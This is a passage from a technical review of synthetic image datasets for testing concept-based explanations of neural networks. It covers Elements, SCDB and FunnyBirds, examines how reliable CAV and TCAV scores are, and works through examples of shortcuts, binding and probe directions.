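| Navon letters | Drawn | Shape, texture | – | – | – | Image | One | Yes | User chooses a factor |
| Trifeature | Drawn | Shape, texture, colour | – | – | – | Image | One | Yes | User chooses a factor |
| 15-shape set | Drawn | Shape | 15 | – | – | Image | Several | No | Yes |
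| CLEVR | Drawn in 3D | Shape, colour, material, size | – | – | – | Image and position | Several | Yes | No, made for questions |
| Elements | Drawn | Shape, texture, colour | 14, or 10 in the simple version | Unlimited | User decides | Image and position | Four | Yes | Yes |
| ConceptShapes | Drawn | Size, outline, colour, stripes | 5 or 9 | 1,000 per class in experiments | – | Image | Two | Yes, through s | Yes, but without the labelled concepts |
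| SHAPES | Drawn | Shape, colour | 5 given, 12 held back | 22,000 | About 5,500 per held-back concept, if evenly spread | Image | One | No | Yes |
| FLUENT's set | Drawn | Invented patterns | 16 | 18,300 for classes, 19,200 for concepts | 600 | Image | Several | No | Yes |

### Why the number of images says little about difficulty

Nicolson and colleagues stress that Elements is far larger than dSprites or 3dshapes. They estimate that even the simple version has about ten billion possible images with just one object. A rough calculation starts with 36 combinations of colour, shape and texture, 103 brightness levels, 33 sizes and around 37,000 positions for an object of average size. Multiplying these gives about 4.5 billion, before counting the different ways the texture can line up with the outline.

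Only the factor of 36 has to do with concepts. Doubling the generator's brightness levels would double the number of images without making a striped triangle harder to recognise. Likewise, each of the three shapes in dSprites appears in 245,760 images that differ only in size, orientation and position.

Accuracy doesn't follow the number of images either. Nicolson and colleagues trained a small network to 99.98% accuracy on unseen Elements images. On SHAPES, an ordinary classifier built on a large pretrained network reached only 89%, although each image has just one main object. The networks and amounts of training data differ, so the comparison isn't clean. But accuracy also varies between networks on the same dataset. On FLUENT, which has 15,000 training images, it ranged from 39.0% for a classifier built on an older pretrained network to 99.7% for one built on a newer network.

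A high image count can also make a test look stricter than it is. If a researcher sets aside a random fifth of dSprites for testing, nearly every test image will have a close copy in the training set, with the same shape moved by one step. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network could recognise the shape in a part of the image where it had never seen it. Testing that requires removing a whole region of positions from the training set.

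More images help in one way, because a network can't memorise an unlimited supply. But a better guide to a task's difficulty is how many concepts the class rule combines, how much clutter the images contain, and whether the network has to work out which properties belong to which object.

### Why it matters to have several objects

To tell a striped triangle from a plain triangle beside a striped square, a network has to link the stripes to the right object, which is called binding. Images with only one object don't require binding, because stripes and a triangle in the same image always mean a striped triangle.

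Suppose a program draws four objects per image, choosing each object's shape evenly from four shapes and its texture evenly from three textures. About 29% of the images will contain a striped triangle, but about 55% will contain both stripes and a triangle, not necessarily in the same object. A network that detects only whether each concept is present can't tell whether the triangle is the striped object. Its best strategy is to predict "striped triangle" whenever it finds both, which would be wrong for about a quarter of all images. The network that Nicolson and colleagues trained on Elements made almost no mistakes, so it must have used some information about which texture belonged to which shape.

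A task can include several objects without requiring binding. In SCDB and the FLUENT set, the class depends on which small shapes or patterns are present, so a model doesn't need to match colours to shapes. In ConceptShapes, both shapes have the same colour, outline and stripes, so a model can't attach these to the wrong shape. Of the sets in the table, only Elements and CLEVR have several objects, each with its own shape, colour and surface.

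SCDB tests something related, because its class rules apply to shapes on the large shape, while other shapes lie outside it as distractions. A network may therefore need to use a shape's position, though it can ignore its colour.

Images with several objects can also test whether a method can locate a concept. If each image had one large object in the middle, a method that always highlights the centre would look successful.

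### Choosing a set

The best dataset depends on what the researcher wants to find out. Nicolson and colleagues needed a dataset to answer three questions: whether the network represents a concept, whether it uses the concept for its prediction, and how it represents correlated concepts. Researchers may also want to test location.

A fixed set such as dSprites or SCDB lets different teams compare results on identical images. Results from a generator such as Elements or ConceptShapes are comparable only if the teams use the same settings, and a ConceptShapes result means little without the value of s.

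Researchers often alter the colours of training images at random so that a network learns to cope with different lighting, but this can make colour labels wrong. Opsahl and Antun cropped their training images at random but did not alter the colours.

| Question | What the set needs | Suitable sets | Less suitable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the concept represented? | Images with and without the concept that are otherwise similar | Elements, dSprites, 3dshapes, Navon letters, Trifeature, CLEVR, ConceptShapes with s near 0.5 | Google-512, Flickr Material Database and Describable Textures, because their photographs differ in many other ways |
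| Is the concept used? | A class rule that a network can't follow without the concept | Elements, SHAPES, SCDB, the 15-shape set; 3dshapes, Navon letters and Trifeature if the concept is the label | ConceptShapes, because its class rule doesn't include the labelled concepts; FLUENT's set, because of possible background shortcuts |
| Where is the concept? | Known positions, preferably with several objects | Elements, CLEVR, SCDB (roughly), GTSRB for letters | 3dshapes, Navon letters and Trifeature, because they show one central or large object |
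| How are correlated concepts stored? | Versions that differ only in the correlation | Elements, ConceptShapes, CLEVR, Navon letters, Trifeature, and 3dshapes with some images left out | GTSRB, because sign designs fix the correlations; the 15-shape set, because each object has only one concept |

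## When does a generated dataset give a known correct answer?

Whoever writes an image generator knows the exact rule for labelling its images, but a network can often reproduce the labels in some other way. Suppose the class is "contains a triangle", and in the training set every triangle is red and nothing else is. A network that checks only for red will classify every training image correctly. Explaining its predictions by the presence of triangles would match the class rule but be wrong, because the network uses only colour.

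Kaczyńska, Sienkiewicz and Ślęzak (2025), in *Accumulated Local Effects and Graph Neural Networks for link prediction*, make the same point about networks that predict links in graphs. If a network hasn't learned the relation built into the data, a good explanation should show what it learned instead, and the mismatch points to a problem with the network, not the explanation. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a way to imitate an existing classifier with a concept bottleneck model. The method picks concepts that reduce disagreement with the original classifier, so, as the paper notes, if the original relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck model will too.

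Other researchers have assumed that a good fit to the labels is enough. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, drew images with up to two circles, two squares and two crosses, and computed each label from a weighted count of the shapes. They argue that a network that estimates the label correctly must have learned the weights, which can therefore serve as the correct explanation. For one of their tasks, this doesn't follow. An image belongs to the class if

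1 × (number of first shape) − 0.5 × (number of second shape) ≥ 0

Each image has at most two of each shape, so the left side is negative only when the first shape is absent and the second is present. Changing the weight from 0.5 to any smaller positive number, such as 0.1, leaves every label the same. So even if a classifier labels every image correctly, we can't tell from its labels which of these weights it uses, if any. In the other tasks, the network outputs a number instead of a yes or no, and the labels do determine how much each shape adds.

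Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also checked their networks with LIME, a method that hides parts of an image and records how the output changes. On the yes-or-no task with shapes, the distance between LIME's heatmap and the one implied by the weights was 0.07, where 0 means identical, but it was 0.36 when they ran LIME with very few samples. The LIME check is better evidence than accuracy because it comes from testing the network itself, although comparing heatmaps of a few shapes is fairly coarse.

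### Why Elements has a class for every combination

Nicolson and colleagues concede that knowing how concepts relate to classes in the data isn't enough to test faithfulness. They try to address this through their choice of classes. The simple version of Elements has 69 classes, one for every combination of two or three properties. A network that ignored texture would confuse striped triangles with spotted triangles, and one that ignored shape would confuse striped triangles with striped squares. Because every combination is equally likely, the network couldn't infer the property it ignored from the others.

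This only works if accuracy is very high. The standard version has 153 classes, and each image belongs to few of them. If the generator samples properties evenly, a network that predicted "no" for every class would be right about 90% of the time. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on this version that reached 99.98% accuracy. If that figure is an average over all classes, always missing even one three-property class would have lowered it by about 0.03 percentage points, which is more than the network's total error. In that case, the network must have detected every class at least some of the time.

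If you turn a striped triangle into a spotted one, the result is another image the generator could have drawn, and the network almost certainly classifies it correctly too. If the change also alters the correct label, the network's output therefore depends on texture.

Nicolson and colleagues also infer that the network must represent the individual concepts in a linearly separable way just before its final layer, which means that a flat boundary can separate, for example, red from not red. The final layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of activations, so high accuracy shows that a flat boundary separates "red squares" from everything else, but not necessarily that one separates red from not red.

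Suppose there are two colours, two shapes and one object per image, and the last layer has two activations with these values:

| | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Blue | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

These are the four corners of a square. A straight line can cut off any single corner, so the network can recognise all four combinations perfectly. But the two red images are at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the two blue images. No CAV for red could therefore separate these images, even though the network's answers depend on colour.

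The same thing can happen with all 69 classes, as long as each image has one object. For example, an activation could be 0.75 for red squares, −0.25 for red objects of the other three shapes and 0 for objects in other colours. It still distinguishes red squares from everything else, but its average over red images is 0, the same as for the other colours. If every activation had equal averages across colours, no flat boundary could perfectly separate red images from the rest, because that would require a direction in which red images score higher on average.

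Having four objects per image helps the argument. The network averages its last activations over the whole image, so if the objects don't affect one another's activations, each class score is a sum of four contributions, one per object. For the class "striped red", we can rescale the score so that the contributions of all other kinds of object range from 0 to 1. Four of those objects can add up to 4, and the output must still be no. The output must be yes for an image with one striped red object and three objects that contribute 0, so the striped red object has to contribute more than 4.

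The same reasoning applies to "spotted red" and "solid red". If we add the three scores, each red object contributes more than 4 and each object of another colour at most 3. A flat boundary can therefore separate images in which every object is red from images with no red objects. This is an idealisation, because neighbouring objects can influence the same activations and the reasoning requires correct answers even for very unusual images. Still, the inference seems more plausible for Elements than for a set with one object per image.

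Another difficulty is that the argument is about the last layer, but the CAVs Nicolson and colleagues study come from earlier layers, where high class accuracy does not guarantee flat boundaries. They leave out the final convolutional layer when they compute TCAV scores. Nothing non-linear follows that layer, so the gradient is the same for every image and each CAV's score is exactly 0 or 1.

Their probe accuracies fill part of this gap. Linear classifiers identified colours easily in every layer. They did less well on shapes and textures in one early layer, which Nicolson and colleagues dropped because they wanted CAVs with at least 90% accuracy on unseen images. In the remaining layers, a flat boundary therefore separates the individual concepts, at least for probe images in which all four objects share the property. As with any probe, the accuracies don't show whether later layers use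 the CAV's direction.

High probe accuracy may also have little to do with training. A linear test on the raw pixels can detect an image full of red objects by adding up the red values and subtracting the green and blue ones, and a network with random weights would preserve much of that information. Fitting the same probes to an untrained copy of the network shows how much training raises their accuracy.

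### Partial cues in SCDB

Each of the two classes in SCDB, the set that imitates skin lesions, has three alternative combinations of small shapes. A network doesn't need to learn these combinations to do well. Every C1 combination contains a hexagon or an ellipse, and no C2 combination contains either. Suppose the classes are equally common, each class uses its three combinations equally often, and the images contain no other shapes. Simple cues would then have the following accuracies:

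| Cue | Share of C1 images with it | Share of C2 images with it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagon or ellipse means C1 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 100% |
| Tripod or rectangle means C2 | 0/3 | 3/3 | 100% |
| Ellipse means C1 | 2/3 | 0/3 | 83% |
| Tripod means C2 | 0/3 | 2/3 | 83% |
| Hexagon means C1 | 1/3 | 0/3 | 67% |
| Star means C1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 50% |

The generator's extra shapes never complete a combination for the wrong class, so a C2 image with a star can't also contain a hexagon or an ellipse. The first cue can fail only for C2 images without a star, which all come from the pentagon and tripod combination. Even if every image from that combination contained a misleading hexagon or ellipse, the cue would be right 83% of the time. If a quarter of them did, it would be right 96% of the time.

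The three networks that Lucieri and colleagues trained on SCDB classified 93.5% to 97.5% of test images correctly. A network could plausibly reach that accuracy without responding to stars, although stars occur in four of the six combinations. If an explanation of one of these networks gave stars no role, the class rules couldn't show that it was wrong.

High class accuracy didn't make the concepts easy to predict either. One of the networks classified 95.6% of images correctly, but linear classifiers fitted to its last pooling layer predicted the concepts correctly only 72.8% of the time on average. Two of the ten concepts are unrelated to the class, which may explain some of the difference.

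### When labels determine the concepts

Researchers could look for alternative rules in SCDB by hand. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study the general problem in concept bottleneck models and similar designs. Most of their models received no concept labels and had to learn the concepts from the class labels alone.

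In one task, the label for a pair of handwritten digits is their sum. A single sum can fit many pairs. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives the example of 10, which fits nine ordered pairs. One labelled picture of each digit would settle which pair is correct. A full set of sums can also settle it, because only two zeros add up to 0, and once a model can recognise a zero, the sum of any pair containing one equals the other digit.

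In the other task, the label indicates only whether the sum is odd. A model can then treat every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 and still get every label right. Bortolotti and colleagues measured performance with F1, a score on which 1 is perfect. On the sum task, a concept bottleneck model scored 0.98 for labels and 0.99 for digits. On the odd-or-even task, it scored 0.90 for labels and 0.09 for digits. A different model that was given the correct rule in advance still scored only 0.43 for digits, despite scoring 0.99 for labels. In a version of CLEVR with three classes defined by a logical formula, all the models they tested scored 0.99 for labels and 0.25 or less for concepts.

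Bortolotti and colleagues also prove when this can't happen. Suppose no other choice of concepts and rule gives the same labels for every combination in the training set, apart from reordering the concepts or renaming their values. Then any model that fits the labels as well as possible must have learned the intended concepts and rule. The proof assumes that the image determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that spreading probability over several concept values never improves a model's fit.

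A dataset's designer could therefore look for alternatives before training any model. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary networks, which have no separate concept layer, but the search is still useful for them. It would find alternatives like the hexagon-or-ellipse cue in SCDB.

Another way to find a shortcut is to test the model on combinations it hasn't seen. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck model on the odd-or-even task without any pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. Its label score was 0.99 on familiar kinds of pair and 0.01 on the missing kind. When they also supplied the correct digits during training, the score on the missing kind rose to 0.40. It reached 0.97 only when they also used correct digits to train the part of the model that applies the rule.

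### Redrawing an image with one property changed

The most direct way to find out whether a network uses a concept is to change the concept and nothing else. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier's output f as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is an image, E is an average over images, and do(C = 1) means making the concept present while leaving everything else unchanged. This is not the same as selecting images that contain the concept, since those may also differ in other ways. A generator can change only the concept by drawing each image twice, once with it and once without.

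Goyal and colleagues drew images of a single red or green bar and trained small networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. They varied how closely colour followed direction. To measure the true effect of colour, they redrew every test bar in the other colour, keeping its position and width the same, and averaged the change in the network's output. The table compares this effect with TCAV and with the difference in average output between the original red and green images.

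| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | Difference between red and green images | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the network doesn't use colour, but its average output still differs by 0.21 between red and green images. A network that uses only direction would produce about this difference, because 60% of red bars are horizontal and only 40% of green bars are. The comparison without redrawing therefore reflects how colour and direction are correlated in the dataset, not whether the network uses colour.

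TCAV scores count only the signs of effects, not their sizes, and are usually neutral at 0.5, so a score of 1.00 beside a true effect of 0.58 isn't necessarily an error. A more troubling result came from a set with 90% red horizontal bars and 10% red vertical bars. Redrawing showed no effect of colour, yet the TCAV score was 1.0. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and class misled the method. Alternatively, colour may have had a tiny effect in the same direction for every image, which would be enough for a perfect score.

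The researchers repeated the design with photographs of bathrooms and showers, pasting an object at a fixed place in some of them. The object's true effect was 0.13 when it appeared in 60% of bathrooms and 40% of showers, and 0.60 when it appeared in 95% of bathrooms and 5% of showers. They chose two kinds of scene that are hard to tell apart because the network learned to ignore the object with easier pairs. Whether a network takes a shortcut therefore depends on how hard the intended cue is to use, as well as on how reliable the shortcut is.

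When researchers can't control how the images are made, they have to estimate the effect. Goyal and colleagues trained a model to generate matching pairs of images that differ only in the concept. For the set with 99% and 1% red bars, this gave an estimate of 0.59, close to the true value of 0.58. A second version, which altered real test images instead of generating both images from scratch, gave 0.30. Without the true value, researchers could not have known which estimate was more accurate.

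An average effect can also mislead when the class rule combines several concepts. Suppose each image has one object, equally likely to be any of four shapes, and the class is "striped triangle". Changing the object from plain to striped should change the answer only if it is a triangle, so a network that follows the rule perfectly will show an average effect of 0.25. Measuring each shape separately would give an effect of 1 for triangles and 0 for the other shapes.

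### Concepts that a probe can read but the network doesn't use

Redrawing shows whether the output depends on a property, but not which part of the network is responsible. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) combined redrawing with changes to the activations. They drew 18 classes of image, one for each combination of layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and outline (clean or fuzzy). They tested five networks, three of which had already been trained on large collections of other images.

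The researchers first generated 1,000 sets of positions and sizes and drew each set in all 18 versions. Predictions on these images were right about 98% of the time, so they depended on the intended properties. The researchers then gave each class its own colour. When 99% of a class's training images had that colour, the three pretrained networks still got about 75% right on test images that broke the link, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The networks had partly learned to use colour as a shortcut, which the researchers couldn't have detected with the original test images.

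Lovering and Pavlick fitted linear classifiers to predict each property from the activations. A classifier fitted on only a few classes still reached an accuracy of around 75% on combinations it hadn't seen. They then removed a property, such as layout, by finding the direction that best separated its values and deleting that direction from the activations. After layout was removed, the classifiers predicted it little better than chance, but they could mostly still predict shape and outline.

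After the direction was deleted, all five networks still distinguished classes that differ only in layout far better than chance. If their class predictions had relied on that direction, deleting it should have made them confuse these classes. Deleting more directions lowered accuracy on layout, but also on properties that were supposed to be unaffected.

Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may represent each whole combination as well as its parts, and that the predictions rely on the combinations. They also acknowledge that their deletion method may be at fault, since it removes only linear information and they removed only one direction. The result still weakens the inference from Elements, because a network can depend on a concept, and a probe can find a direction for it, without the network's answer depending on that direction.

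*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer reason why this can happen. It uses drawings of robots made up of nine body parts, sorted into two invented types by a known rule. Feet come in ten varieties, five pointed and five flat, and whether they are pointed affects the robot's type. The training images included only six of these varieties, and the models received a separate concept label for each of the six. In the test set, 40% of the robots had feet of a variety not seen in training, and none of the concept labels described those feet.

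One of the models passes on a vector for each concept instead of a single score, so it could in principle carry the missing information. When Skirzyński and colleagues fitted a probe to the vectors of robots with unfamiliar feet, it distinguished pointed feet from flat ones with 99% accuracy. But probes fitted to robots with familiar feet were right only 30 to 90% of the time on the unfamiliar ones. The model's final layer had also learned only from familiar feet, so it made little use of the information. Even after the researchers corrected every labelled concept, the model did no better than an ordinary network, which was right 88% of the time. A probe set with examples unlike those in the training set can therefore reveal a direction that the rest of the network never learned to use.

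Conversely, a model can use information that its named concepts don't include. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this by rounding each of a model's concept scores to a yes-or-no answer, so that a score of 0.7 became 1. Rounding changed none of the model's answers about the concepts, but in models trained on automatically chosen or labelled concepts, it lowered class accuracy by about as much as inserting the correct concept labels did. For a standard bottleneck model with automatically labelled concepts, inserting the correct labels lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average. The exact scores had contained extra information about the class, so an explanation based only on the named concepts would have been wrong about the model, even though the rule behind the class labels uses only body parts.

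## What have toy images shown about concept vectors?

Nicolson and colleagues tested three assumptions about CAVs on Elements and found that each can fail. A researcher who labels a CAV "red" usually assumes that it means the same thing in every layer, that it represents only red, and that the position of the red objects doesn't matter.

Their network has six convolutional layers, then a step that averages over the image and a final layer that gives the class scores. They trained it until it classified more than 99.99% of the training images correctly, and it reached 99.98% accuracy on unseen images. For each concept and layer, they fitted 30 CAVs, using positive images in which all four objects have the concept.

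### Vectors from different layers

To compare CAVs from two layers, Nicolson and colleagues ask whether a step along one has the same effect as a step along the other. Suppose an image produces activations a₁ in an earlier layer, and the function f turns these into the activations a₂ of a later layer. If v₁ and v₂ are the CAVs for the same concept in the two layers, the consistency error is

error = ‖ f(a₁ + v₁) − (a₂ + v₂) ‖

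The bars denote vector length. The first term comes from taking the step in the earlier layer and passing the result forward, while the second comes from taking the step directly in the later layer. An error of zero means that both steps have the same effect on the rest of the network. In the experiments, each step was typically 1% of the average length of the layer's activations, to keep the altered activations realistic.

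For the error to be zero on every image, a step along v₁ must shift the later layer by exactly the same amount wherever the step starts. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires f to be a linear function plus a part that repeats itself exactly after each step of v₁. Neural networks are unlikely to meet this condition because they contain non-linear functions such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose v₁ adds 1 to a number that then passes through a ReLU:

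| Before the step | After the step | Change in the ReLU's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −3 | −2 | 0 |

No single v₂ can match all three changes, because that would require the number to stay on the same side of zero for every image.

Nicolson and colleagues found no consistent pairs of vectors, either on Elements or in a network trained on ImageNet. Even when they adjusted v₂ specifically to minimise the error, the error didn't reach zero. This matters less for TCAV than it might seem, because a TCAV score depends only on whether a step raises or lowers the class score, and two vectors can give the same result there even if they fail the exact test.

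TCAV scores for the same concept can conflict between layers. For the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score for "cross" was above the level of random vectors in the fourth convolutional layer and below it in the fifth. Probe accuracy for shapes was above 93% in both layers, so it gives no reason to distrust either result. But the positive images for "cross" contain four crosses and therefore no squares, so a step towards them should lower the class score for "solid red squares" or leave it unchanged. The positive result in the fourth layer is therefore probably misleading. With photographs, there would be no class rule to suggest which layer to trust.

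To measure how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues define a layer consistency score. If p is the share of layers in which a concept's TCAV score is above the random level, then

consistency = |2(p − 0.5)|

The score is 1 if all layers are on the same side and 0 if they are evenly split. On the simple version of Elements, which has ten concepts and 69 classes, the average over all 690 combinations was 0.841. For comparison, if each of four layers fell on either side at random, the average would be 0.375. (A selection of concepts and classes in the ImageNet network averaged 0.868.)

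The average does not show that a minority of combinations had serious conflicts between layers. About 5.5% of the combinations scored 0, and 23% scored 0.5 or less. Nicolson and colleagues left out one early layer and the last convolutional layer. If the score covers the remaining four, the only possible value above 0.5 is 1, so the layers agreed completely in about 77% of combinations.

They suggest that CAVs from different layers capture different aspects of a concept, and recommend fitting CAVs in several layers. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead merges the CAVs from several layers into one vector, translates it back into each layer and computes TCAV scores there. The scores vary much less between layers, but the merging procedure is trained to reduce this variation, so their stability is not evidence that they are correct. He and colleagues tested the method on networks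 trained on ImageNet, where the correct scores are unknown. Elements would allow a stricter test, such as checking whether the merged vector for "cross" lowers the score for "solid red squares".

### When red and triangles go together

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled if it also responds to a concept other than the one on its label. To produce entanglement, they trained networks on the three versions of Elements described earlier: a balanced version, a one-way version in which only triangles can be red, and a two-way version in which red and triangles always occur together.

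They then measured the cosine between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle". They found no positive association in the balanced version. In the one-way version the cosine was slightly positive, and in the two-way version it was close to the cosine between two CAVs for the same concept fitted with different random images.

The probe images changed along with the training images, so the similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" does not show that the network had merged the two concepts. The positive images for "red" contain red objects with shapes that occur in the dataset. In the two-way version, these can only be triangles, and the positive images for "triangle" can only be red. Both CAVs were therefore fitted to images of four red triangles and would have been nearly identical in any network. Probing the network with red squares and blue triangles from the balanced version could show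 whether it had merged the concepts.

Entanglement also affected the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers in the balanced version. In the one-way version, red had a high score too, although the class rule doesn't mention colour. Nicolson and colleagues argue that this score is misleading. The CAV for "red" partly points in the same direction as the one for "triangle", so a step along the "red" CAV can raise the class score even if the network ignores colour.

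The evidence that the network ignores colour is that it correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles, out of 5,000 test images in total. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a network that output "yes" for every image would also classify those 2,374 correctly. So would a network that output "yes" for striped triangles and, wrongly, for any image with a red triangle and stripes on some other object. Such networks would make mistakes only on the other 2,626 images, so the error rate on those matters too. It was probably low, since the networks in the study were trained to near-perfect accuracy over all classes.

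Even perfect accuracy on all 5,000 images wouldn't settle the question, because TCAV measures changes in the class score, and a score can change without changing the answer. Suppose a network starts at −5, adds 10 if the image contains a striped triangle, adds 1 if it contains anything red, and answers "yes" if the total is positive:

| | No red | Some red |
|---|---|---|
| Striped triangle | 5 | 6 |
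| No striped triangle | −5 | −4 |

The network gets every answer right, yet red always raises its output score. A high TCAV score for red would then describe the network accurately. A small bonus like this is plausible in the one-way version, where every red object is a triangle and is therefore more likely than other objects to be a striped triangle.

Redrawing the images, as in the experiment with red and green bars described earlier, is the most direct way to decide between the two explanations. In the one-way version, triangles can have any colour, so redrawing a red triangle in blue doesn't produce an unfamiliar kind of object. If recolouring leaves the class score unchanged, both in images with a striped triangle and in images without one, the network isn't using colour and the TCAV score is wrong.

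### Why "red" also means "not blue"

On the balanced version, CAVs for different colours had negative cosine similarities, as did CAVs for other mutually exclusive concepts. Moving towards red therefore also meant moving away from blue and green. Nicolson and colleagues think this happens because the network uses opposing directions for concepts that can't occur together. An object can have only one colour, so finding red is evidence against blue.

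However, the choice of probe images may be enough to explain it. A layer could have a separate activation for each of three colours, so that an image full of red objects gives (1, 0, 0) and an image full of blue objects gives (0, 0, 1). The random negative images contain all three colours and average (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Subtracting the negative average from the positive average gives (⅔, −⅓, −⅓) for red and (−⅓, −⅓, ⅔) for blue. The cosine between these two vectors is −0.5, even though the layer stores the colours separately.

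By the same calculation, the vectors for any two concepts in a group of k equally common, mutually exclusive concepts have a cosine of −1/(k − 1). This is −0.5 for three colours but only −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues found weaker negative cosines in the standard version of Elements, which has six colours, and suggested that the larger group was the reason. They doubt that the pattern would appear in photographs, where concepts rarely divide into groups like these.

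This effect can change how a TCAV score should be interpreted. If the network's score for "blue squares" depends on the blue activation but not the red one, a step along the red CAV still lowers that score by reducing the blue activation, so the TCAV score for red is 0. This result is reasonable if "red" means that red objects replace blue ones, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network reacts to red itself.

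### Stripes on the left and stripes on the right

The maps in a convolutional layer preserve the rough layout of the image, so a CAV has separate weights for each place in the image. Nicolson and colleagues measure the length of the part of the CAV for each place and call this length the spatial norm. Where the spatial norm is near zero, changes in the activations there contribute almost nothing to the TCAV score.

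With ordinary probe images, the spatial norms averaged over many CAVs were even across the image, but the norms of an individual CAV can be uneven, which is another reason not to rely on a single one. When the researchers drew probe images with the concept only on the left or only on the right, the resulting CAVs had large spatial norms on that side and norms near zero elsewhere.

This alone doesn't show that the network's answer depends on position. Any layer that preserves the image's layout would produce uneven CAVs from uneven probe images, even if later layers weighted every position equally. So the researchers also computed TCAV scores in a network trained on classes that depend on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, the scores for "stripes", "triangle", "stripes on the left" and "triangle on the left" were high, while those for "stripes on the right"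 and "triangle on the right" often didn't differ significantly from the scores of random vectors. A step towards stripes on the left raised the class score, but there was little sign that a step towards stripes on the right had an effect.

The class rule requires this result, so it mainly confirms that the method can detect a dependence on position. Another useful test would be a class without a position, such as "striped circles", for which the left and right CAVs should have similar scores. The method could then reveal an unintended dependence on position in other networks. Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that convolutional networks don't automatically respond the same way to an object wherever it appears, though they can learn to.

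They also tried the method on a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches. After the transformer was trained on the position classes, its TCAV scores also differed between left and right, but much less than those of a ResNet-50. They describe this result as preliminary.

If position is irrelevant to a concept, it makes sense to prevent the CAV from depending on it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that probes designed to respond equally wherever a concept appears captured the intended concept better than ordinary ones. But such a probe can't distinguish stripes on the left from stripes on the right.

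### Is a classifier the right way to find the direction?

A CAV is usually fitted by training a classifier to separate images with a concept from images without it. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Navigating Neural Space* that this method is itself flawed, because the direction that best separates the images may not be the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

For example, suppose a concept adds 1 to the first of two activations, while a brighter background raises both equally:

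| | Dark background | Medium background | Bright background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the concept | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| With the concept | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 2) |

The first activation alone can't separate images with the concept from images without it, because the values 1 and 2 occur in both groups. Subtracting the second activation removes the background's effect, leaving 1 with the concept and 0 without it. The best classifier therefore has the weights (1, −1). But adding the concept to an image changes the activations by (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away from the classifier's weight vector.

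A TCAV score based on the classifier can then be wrong. If a class score depends only on the second activation, adding the concept does not change that score. But a step along (1, −1) lowers the score for every image, so the concept appears to count against the class.

Pahde and colleagues study a more general version with random noise. The concept again adds 1 to the first activation. Some of the noise is equally strong in all directions, with variance σ², and some lies along a line at an angle φ to the second axis. If the first weight is fixed at 1, the weights that keep the noise lowest are

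(1, −sin φ cos φ / (σ² + cos² φ))

With φ = 45° and σ² = 0.1, the weights are about (1, −0.83), 40° from the concept's true direction. They prove that two common kinds of classifier, logistic regression and support vector machines, tend to learn such weights instead of the correct ones.

Pahde and colleagues predict the activations from the concept, rather than the concept from the activations, and use the result as a "pattern-based" CAV. When a concept is either present or absent, this CAV is the difference of means described earlier. In the table above, the averages are (2, 1) and (1, 1), so the difference is (1, 0), as it should be. Wenkmann and Garreau trace the formula to work from 2019. Pahde and colleagues add the argument that it points in a better direction, and they test that claim.

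The pattern-based CAV also behaves better when the activations have different scales. If one activation is multiplied by 10, the concept's effect on that activation grows tenfold, and so does the activation's entry in the pattern-based CAV. The corresponding weight in an unpenalised logistic regression falls to a tenth of its size.

### Tests on controlled images

Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds of CAV on images in which they could add or remove a concept. They printed timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset, and brightened 20% of the images from one age group in a hand X-ray dataset. They also used FunnyBirds, a generator that assembles birds from interchangeable beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. In their version, each of the ten classes has one defining part, such as a particular yellow beak, and the other parts are chosen at random.

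The first experiment compared each CAV with the change in activations between two copies of an image, one with the concept and one without. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older network, the pattern-based CAVs were closer to this change on all three datasets. The classifiers were better at detecting whether the concept was present, so a probe can be accurate even when its direction is a poor match for the change the concept causes.

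However, this comparison favours the pattern-based method, because that method computes a difference between two averages, and the average change between matched copies is also a difference between two averages. The comparison is still relevant to TCAV, which is supposed to measure the effect of adding a concept.

The next test used TCAV scores on FunnyBirds. Since the defining part is the only valid cue to the class, its TCAV score should be far from 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs reached the maximum distance of 0.5 in VGG16 and in EfficientNet-B0, a newer convolutional network, but the classifiers did not. Most of the classifiers were more than 90% accurate on unseen images, so they hadn't simply failed to find the concept. In ResNet18, every method reached the maximum. However, this measure counts only the distance from 0.5, so a score of 0, which would mean that the defining part counts against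 its own class, is as good as a score of 1.

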